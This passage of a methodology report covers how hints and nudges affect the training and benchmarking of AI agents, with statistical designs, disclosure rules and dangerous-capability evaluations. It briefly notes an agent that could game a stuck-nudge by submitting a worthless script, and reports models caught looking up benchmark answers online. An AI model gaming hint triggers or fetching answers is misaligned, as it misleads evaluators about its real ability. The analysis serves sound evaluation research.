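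SAGE and HiLL give hints during training only on problems where every attempt fails, and QuestA approximates this rule by selecting hard problems in advance. Liao and colleagues tested part of the rule on about 4,500 very hard problems. SAGE, which starts without a hint and adds detail only after every attempt fails, scored 59.2, while a version that always gave a hint with the same middle level of detail scored 58.3.

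The rule would suit nudges well. A trainer could run eight bare episodes of a task and repeat them with stall warnings only if all eight fail. The agent in the stall example succeeds in 52% of its bare runs, so it would fail all eight only about 0.3% of the time. Nearly all its training would therefore be bare, and it would gain as much from avoiding a stall as it would if warnings were never given.

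The trainer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time the harness sends a hint. In the stall example, a warning raises success after a stall from 10% to 70%, so a penalty of 0.6 would make the expected reward after a stall the same with or without a warning. A warned agent would earn 0.4 for recovering and −0.6 for failing, so it could still learn to use the warning.

GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts fail, three of them triggered a warning, and each warning carries a penalty of 0.1. Those three get an advantage of −1.29 and the other five get 0.77, the same size as the advantages in the example with three real successes. A small penalty would therefore have a large effect on tasks where the agent has no successes to learn from. Penalizing warnings only in successful episodes would prevent this.

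The agent might also learn to avoid triggering hints instead of learning to solve the problem. With ExploitBench's stuck nudge, it could submit a worthless script every 49 turns to keep the nudge from appearing.

**Credit only for actions before the hint.** The agent chose these actions without help, but if the trainer rewards them based on the final outcome, the six useless edits that led to the warning also get credit, while the recovery that followed gets none. A better version would score the agent's position just before the hint. In ExploitBench, the trainer could count only the flags earned before the first nudge. Where the grader scores only the finished work, the trainer could save the state at that point, run several continuations without hints, and use their average reward, though this requires many more episodes.

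None of the experiments above penalizes the agent for hints or limits credit to the actions before them, so none directly supports these two rules. HiLL comes closest to the first, but its penalty applies to the hint writer.

A trainer can delete the hint between the attempt and the update, so that the model learns to do the same thing without help. But GRPO assumes that the attempts came from the policy it is updating, and these came from a policy conditioned on the hint.

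The standard correction multiplies each attempt's contribution by the attempt's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. This ratio equals exp(−reliance), where reliance is measured over the whole attempt. An attempt with a reliance of 3 gets about 5% of its normal weight, and one with a reliance of 100, which a long agent run can easily reach, gets almost none. Without the correction, the update is no longer the gradient of the reward the model is meant to maximise, and training can become unstable.

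Liao and colleagues tested the uncorrected version on the same very hard problems, where it scored 56.5, compared with 59.2 when the hint stayed in view. Agent-RLVR also updates the model without the hint, and its model still improved, perhaps because DPO can learn from stored attempts that the current model didn't produce. Deleting the skill text also helped the models that Liu, He and colleagues fine-tuned, though it taught them to cite guidance that wasn't there. These results are evidence against combining this rule with GRPO, but not with every training method.

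### When dependence is acceptable

Dependence on hints does little harm if the agent will always run in the same harness. A company that sells a coding agent with its own harness can make sure the agent receives stall warnings, and its customers care only about how well the agent and harness work together. Choi and colleagues designed Harness-Aware Distillation for this situation.

Whether a developer can keep providing hints after training depends on where they come from. A fixed rule that counts repeated errors works as well on a customer's task as on a training task. But the hint writers in Agent-RLVR, SAGE and HiLL read a reference solution, and QuestA copies part of one into the question. Nobody has a reference solution for a customer's unsolved problem, so a model that depends on such hints will have to work without them. A developer can keep a coach model running to provide hints,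 but has to pay for it on every task and may need to retrain the agent when the coach changes.

Dependence is also a poor choice for a model that other people will run in their own harnesses, as most API customers do. Even a developer who controls the harness will probably want to change it. After Kim and colleagues renamed and merged the tools, some of their trained agents solved fewer than half as many tasks as before.

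Training with hints may not be better even when the hints are permanent. In the stall example, the agent trained with warnings scored 79% with them. The agent trained without warnings stalled in only 10% of episodes and scored 73% when it ran without them. If warnings helped this agent after a stall as much as they helped the untrained agent, it would also score 79% with them, and the developer would gain nothing from the first agent's dependence on warnings.

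That calculation assumes that an agent trained without warnings will still respond to them. One of the agents that Kim and colleagues trained with little help gained nothing when they later gave it more. A developer with a permanent harness should therefore compare agents trained with and without hints in that harness, and accept dependence only if the one trained with hints does clearly better.

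## How should a benchmark test for hint effects and report them?

A benchmark that sends hints should also run the same tasks without them and publish both scores. The gap between the scores is the overall hint effect, but it doesn't show which hint mattered, or whether the wording, the interruption or the timing made the difference. Testing for these requires further comparisons, some of which need thousands of runs unless the tester can restart an agent from a saved point.

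### Designing the comparison

#### Hints on and off

The simplest test runs every task in both conditions, with the same model, tools and limits. It measures the effect of the whole set of hints. The number of runs it needs depends on the size of the effect. If the success rate is *p*₁ without hints and *p*₂ with them, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

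independent runs for 80% power, which means that four out of five such tests would give a statistically significant result (*p* below 0.05). For a rise from 40% to 50%, this comes to 385 runs per condition. ExploitBench has 123 per model. At its prices, 385 runs of GPT-5.5 with nudges and 385 without would cost about $45,500.

The two conditions should alternate, because the model may change during a long test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) found that some providers replace a model's weights under the same name without notice.

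Two conditions with the same turn limit can still differ in cost. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) ran two open models on ExploitBench with a limit of 2,000 turns. In the bare condition, a run ended when the model stopped calling tools. In the other, the harness asked the model to continue, and had it summarise the transcript whenever it grew too long. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average from 3.07 flags per run to 4.90, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's from 3.02 to 5.39. But on the 21 bugs with published costs, a bare DeepSeek run cost $0.21 and a continued one $3.36, so the price of one continued run would buy 16 bare runs. A third condition that spends the same money on repeated bare runs would show whether the hint works better than trying again.

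A request to continue is the easiest hint to test because the run would have ended without it. If the harness has sent no other hint, the flags earned before the first stop give the score without hints, and the total at the end gives the score with them, so both scores come from the same run. Kang and colleagues also analyzed their runs this way and found that both models earned more flags after the first stop.

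#### Each hint alone

A tester who turns on several hints at once can't tell which one worked, and testing each one alone can also mislead. Kang and colleagues' method has two parts. The harness restarts the model from a summary once at least 4 of its last 20 responses are attempts to stop, and the summaries must describe an unachieved goal as "not yet found" instead of "impossible". The table gives DeepSeek's average number of flags with each combination of these parts.

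| When the harness restarts the model | Ordinary summaries | Reworded summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the transcript is too long | 5.95 | 5.32 |
| Also after repeated stops | 6.14 | 6.65 |

The new wording added half a flag when the harness also restarted the model after repeated stops, but reduced the count by 0.6 of a flag when it didn't. With 21 bugs and three runs of each, differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, a tester who tried the new wording alone would have discarded a change that helps when combined with restarts.

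ExploitBench's three nudges have eight on/off combinations. Running all eight equally often takes no more runs in total than a single on/off comparison, because each nudge is on in half the runs and every run counts towards the estimates for all three. Detecting that one nudge changes the effect of another takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single nudge's effect of the same size.

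#### A neutral message at the same moment

A hint both interrupts the agent and informs it. To separate these effects, the harness can run the agent with a neutral message, such as "The run is still in progress", sent whenever it would have sent the real hint. Comparing these runs with runs that have no message measures the effect of the interruption, and comparing them with runs that have the real hint measures the effect of the hint's content. The Witness study used a control prompt based on the same idea.

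Neutral messages are hard to write. If the message arrives only when the agent is stuck, the agent may take its arrival as a warning. If the agent stops early, any message keeps the run going, so the comparison can test only the effect of the request's wording.

This design adds only one condition, but the effects to be measured are smaller. If the interruption accounts for five of the ten points in the earlier example, detecting the other five (a rise from 45% to 50%) takes about 1,560 runs per condition.

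#### The same hint at unrelated times

To test the trigger, the harness sends the hint at times unrelated to how the run is going. Copying the schedule of another hinted run works better than choosing turns at random, because a stall detector sends many hints in some runs and none in others. If the other run received warnings at turns 60 and 140, this one does too. This keeps the number of hints and their usual timing about the same, except in runs that end before a scheduled turn.

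If the copied schedule works as well as the detector, the agent benefits from reminders, but the harness doesn't need to know when the agent is stuck. The hint text has to be true whenever it appears, which rules out "You have not submitted anything for 50 turns". This comparison requires one more condition, and the difference is again likely to be small.

#### Continuations from one saved state

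The strongest design saves the run when a hint is due, then continues it several times with the hint and several times without. Everything before the hint is identical, so any difference in the results must come from the hint or from randomness in later replies.

Comparing only the continuations after a stall can save many runs. Suppose 40% of runs stall, and a warning raises success after a stall from 10% to 35%. The other runs succeed 60% of the time. Overall success then rises from 40% to 50%, the change that took 385 runs per condition to detect. The comparison after a stall takes about 40 continuations per condition, because the difference is 25 points and the runs that never stalled add no noise. Collecting 40 stalled states would take about 100 runs, each of which can end at its first stall. Multiplying the 25 points by the 40% of runs that stall gives the overall effect of ten points.

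This design is technically difficult because the tester has to save the agent's files, running programs and transcript, and any hidden reasoning the provider stores. The tester can't restore a live website to its earlier state, so the design suits closed environments such as ExploitBench's containers better than web browsing.

Kang and colleagues call for experiments of this kind to explain one of their results. When DeepSeek restarted from a summary that described some goal as impossible, it next tried to stop after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. The pessimistic summaries may have caused the earlier stops, or hard bugs may have caused both the pessimism and the earlier stops. Restarting DeepSeek from the same state with and without the pessimistic sentence would distinguish between these explanations.

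### When totals aren't enough

ExploitBench reports that nudges raised GPT-5.5's count of Tier 3 bugs from 13 to 22 out of 41. The strength of that evidence depends on how many bugs the model gained and how many it lost. An exact paired test ignores the bugs whose result didn't change and calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur if gains and losses were equally likely.

| Bugs gained | Bugs lost | Net change | *p* |
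|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | +9 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3 | +9 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 6 | +9 | 0.08 |

The totals alone are consistent with every row. The bug-by-bug results on the benchmark's website match the top row, with nine bugs gained and none lost, which is about as strong as the evidence for a change of nine can be. The same test gives a *p* of 0.73 for Mythos Preview's five losses and three gains at the top of the scale.

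Even a p-value of 0.004 needs some caution, because Lee and Brumley tested nine models and GPT-5.5 stands out partly because it changed the most. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. GPT-5.5's result meets the corrected threshold for nine models at one tier (0.0056) but not for nine models at four tiers (0.0014). The correction is strict when comparisons overlap, as results at neighbouring tiers do. A benchmark can avoid disputes over how many comparisons to count by naming its main comparison before the runs start.

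Repeated runs on one task are not independent, which can help or hurt. Because each bug appears in both conditions, differences in difficulty between bugs cancel out. If half the variation in outcomes comes from some tasks being harder than others, comparing results within each task reduces the 385 runs per condition to about 190. But a hint may also help on some tasks and not on others. With *T* tasks and *k* runs of each task per condition, the squared standard error of the average effect is

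(variance of the effect between tasks) / *T* + (run-to-run variance) / (*T* × *k*)

More runs shrink only the last term. If a nudge's true effect varies between bugs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error with 41 bugs can't fall below 3.1 points, however many times the tester runs each one. The extra term, for variation between bugs, matters for claims about V8 bugs in general but not for claims about these 41. For a general claim, adding a new task helps more than rerunning an old one.

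Testers also need a rule for which runs count, so that they can't pick the best ones. Lee and Brumley had five runs per bug for Anthropic's models but three for the others, so they counted the three Anthropic runs with the lowest seed numbers and used the other two to check reliability.

Deciding when to stop collecting data carries a similar risk. When there is no real effect, a tester who checks for significance five times during data collection and stops at the first *p* below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time. It is much safer to stop based on the estimate's precision. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that adds runs where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

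### What to read in the logs

Scores can show that hints made a difference, but finding out why usually requires reading the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. The log should record each hint's text, the turn on which it arrived, what triggered it and who or what wrote it.

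A hint can't change the success rate by more than the share of runs in which it fires. If it fires in 6% of runs, the limit is six percentage points. A larger gap between conditions must come from chance or from some other difference, such as more crashes in one of them.

The few turns after a hint show whether the agent submitted old work, tried something new, repeated itself or ignored the message. If the hint asked the agent to submit, file timestamps show whether the submitted script existed before the hint arrived. Counts of these responses need a comparison too, since a stuck agent sometimes changes course by itself. The harness can provide one by running the trigger silently in runs without hints and recording when it would have sent a hint. Meta did something similar with Wink, checking some sessions for problems without sending any advice.

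Comparing the runs that received a hint with those that didn't gives the wrong answer about the hint's effect. In the stall example from the section on training, agents succeeded in 70% of the episodes with a warning and 80% of those without one, which makes the warning look harmful even though it raised success after a stall from 10% to 70%. Warned agents did worse because they had stalled. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behaviour appears in successes and in failures, then estimating its link to success with controls for task and model. They advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. If a model labels the logs, they also recommend having people check a sample of the labels, preferably from runs not used to write the labelling rules.

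Logs can also expose broken tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Two model judges read each log alongside the reference answer, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks that consistently.

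Such tasks also obscure hint effects. If half the tasks are impossible to pass, a hint that raises the score on the rest by 20 points raises the overall score by only 10. If the grader is faulty, a hint could even raise scores by pushing agents towards a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

### Crashes and computing resources

A table of why runs ended, with a column for each condition, is an easy way to check whether some conditions crashed more often than others. Kang and colleagues published such figures for their bare runs. Of DeepSeek's 123 runs, 119 ended because the model stopped, three because of an execution error and one because the transcript was too long. MiMo had no execution errors, but nine of its runs hit a limit on reply length.

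When one condition crashes more often, the result can depend on how the tester counts crashes. Suppose each condition has 100 runs. Without hints, 5 crash and 40 succeed. With hints, 15 crash and 45 succeed. If the tester excludes crashes, the hint adds 11 points (53% against 42%). If crashes count as failures, it adds five. If every crashed run without hints would have succeeded and every crashed run with hints would have failed, it adds nothing. Reporting all three figures is better than choosing one, especially if hints cause crashes by making runs longer. Gemini's nudged runs on ExploitBench needed all three figures because their API failures tripled.

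Counting crashes doesn't catch every effect of the computing setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount. From that level to no limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six points.

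Raising the limit to three times the recommendation reduced errors to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than noise because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost four. Fewer crashes can explain less than half of that rise, and the rest came from agents that could now install large packages or run test suites that need a lot of memory.

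Resource limits could also distort a test of hints. An agent that keeps working after a hint may use more memory than one that gives up, so a tight limit could hide a benefit that customers with bigger machines would see. Runs with and without hints should use the same machines over the same days. Anthropic suggests publishing two figures for each task, the resources it is guaranteed and the level at which the system kills it, and setting them so that scores at both levels agree within noise. Its researchers distrust leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match, and a two-point hint effect measured on two different clusters should be treated the same way.

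### Metering help in bits

A benchmark can also allow help and count it against the agent. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* tried this on tasks such as setting up an email account or installing a model on a new server. The researchers divided the tasks into milestones. When an agent failed a milestone in all ten unaided attempts, they measured how much expert help it needed to pass.

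Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from zero to 26%. Alone, they can't distinguish an agent that is close to succeeding from one that is nowhere near, which is what the measure was meant to do.

AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a later implementation for its Inspect software, documents the method, called expert best-of-*N*. At each step, the agent proposes 16 actions, which the software ranks from most to least probable. An expert picks one that makes progress. Picking the action at rank *i* costs

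log₂(*i* × (*i* + 1)) bits

so the top action costs 1 bit, the third about 3.6 and the last about 8.1. The fractions 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. If someone picked actions at random with those probabilities, the chance of making all the expert's choices would be 2 to the power of minus the total bits. A run that needed 10 bits matches odds of about one in a thousand, and a run that needed 20 bits about one in a million.

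Mary Phuong, the paper's first author, explained in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, that the hope is that a count of bits will change fairly smoothly as models improve. Unlike pass-or-fail results, it would then give warning before a model starts to pass.

Even if the expert always picks the top action, a 20-step task uses 20 bits, so totals on this measure are comparable only between agents on the same task. A careless expert makes the agent look worse than it is. The work is also slow, because the expert would have to read up to 4,800 proposed actions on a 300-turn ExploitBench run.

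The formula doesn't fit written hints either, because a coach can write anything instead of choosing from a ranked list. The closest substitute is hint reliance, from the section on training. It is also a logarithm, so it can be converted to bits, and a reliance of 3.0 equals about 4.3 bits. But it also rises when a hint changes only the agent's phrasing, whereas expert bits count only the choice of action. A benchmark could instead limit its coach to a fixed menu of messages. If the menu had eight equally likely messages, each hint would count as 3 bits, whatever the agent did with it.

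Google DeepMind's later *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends the simpler half of the method, advising evaluators to capture gradual improvement where they can, for example with milestones. ExploitBench's sixteen flags do this without an expert. For most benchmarks, milestones in runs without hints are the better choice. Counting bits of expert help makes sense for a few dangerous tasks on which every model still scores zero.

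### Rules on hints and human help

Zhu and colleagues want models to be compared on a fixed harness, with a version number that changes whenever the harness does. They point to graphics card tests, where nobody compares scores from different driver versions. Under this rule, rewording a stall warning would create a new version, and old scores would no longer be comparable. The rule protects comparisons over time but does not address whether the harness should send hints.

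The Holistic Agent Leaderboard treats the harness as something to measure. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. Shared software records the cost and full log of every run, but the agent itself can be any program that accepts a task and returns an answer. Hints inside that program therefore count as part of a named agent design, and on some benchmarks readers can compare that design with a general-purpose one running the same model. Such comparisons used to be rare, and only two of the nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of these models with the same design.

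This approach depends on someone checking the logs. One of the leaderboard's customer-service designs, which gave agents worked examples, had a data leak that invalidated its results. A label such as "few-shot agent" would not have revealed the leak. Kapoor and colleagues found it through automated log analysis after paying for the runs, and left the design out.

ExploitBench combines the two approaches by using one fixed harness for its main result and labelling nudged entries separately. This is the best design for other leaderboards, provided that their default ranking, unlike ExploitBench's, contains only bare runs.

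Human help needs stricter rules than a nudge does, because another team can rerun a nudge but not a person's judgement. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for testing personal service agents, asks testers to keep the model and configuration fixed and to record any additional human help separately. In its test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went further and barred its experts from contributing ideas. Leaderboard operators could apply either rule, but they would need the logs to check compliance. Kirgis and colleagues say that SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs with their results. They want this to become the default for new models as well, with controlled access to logs that contain private data or trade secrets. They also want a public register of the known faults in each benchmark.

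### Reporting help that nobody planned

Agents sometimes get help that the tester never meant to give. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that for measurement it matters whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew it was cheating. It describes how Scale AI, a data company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks tested the effect of this unplanned help, and performance fell by about 15%.

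AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a more recent test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI disclosed that a setup error had provided extra starting access.

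Like a hint, this access makes it unclear how much of the result is due to the model. If Sol had the access too, its failures show that the access alone was not enough, and the comparison between the models is still valid. It is less certain that the models can break into a network this secure from the intended starting point. After any error of this kind, testers can check the successful runs for signs that the agent used the extra access. Runs in which the agent never used it are still good evidence, and a few new runs with the error fixed would resolve the remaining doubt.

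The phrase "every completed run" also needs a count beside it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the lost run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. Readers can tell that the difference hardly matters here only because they have both numbers.

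### What to disclose

A benchmark that uses hints, or allows them, should publish:

- the text, trigger and source of every hint, and whether the source could see the solution
- bare and hinted results for each task, with the number of runs and the margin of error
- how often each hint fired, and how often it would have fired in bare runs
- the limits on turns, time and money, and how much each condition actually used
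- why runs ended in each condition, and how the score treats crashes
- the versions of the model and harness, the dates of the runs and the computing resources
- any human message or unplanned help, and the runs it affected
- the logs, or a way for outside researchers to inspect them
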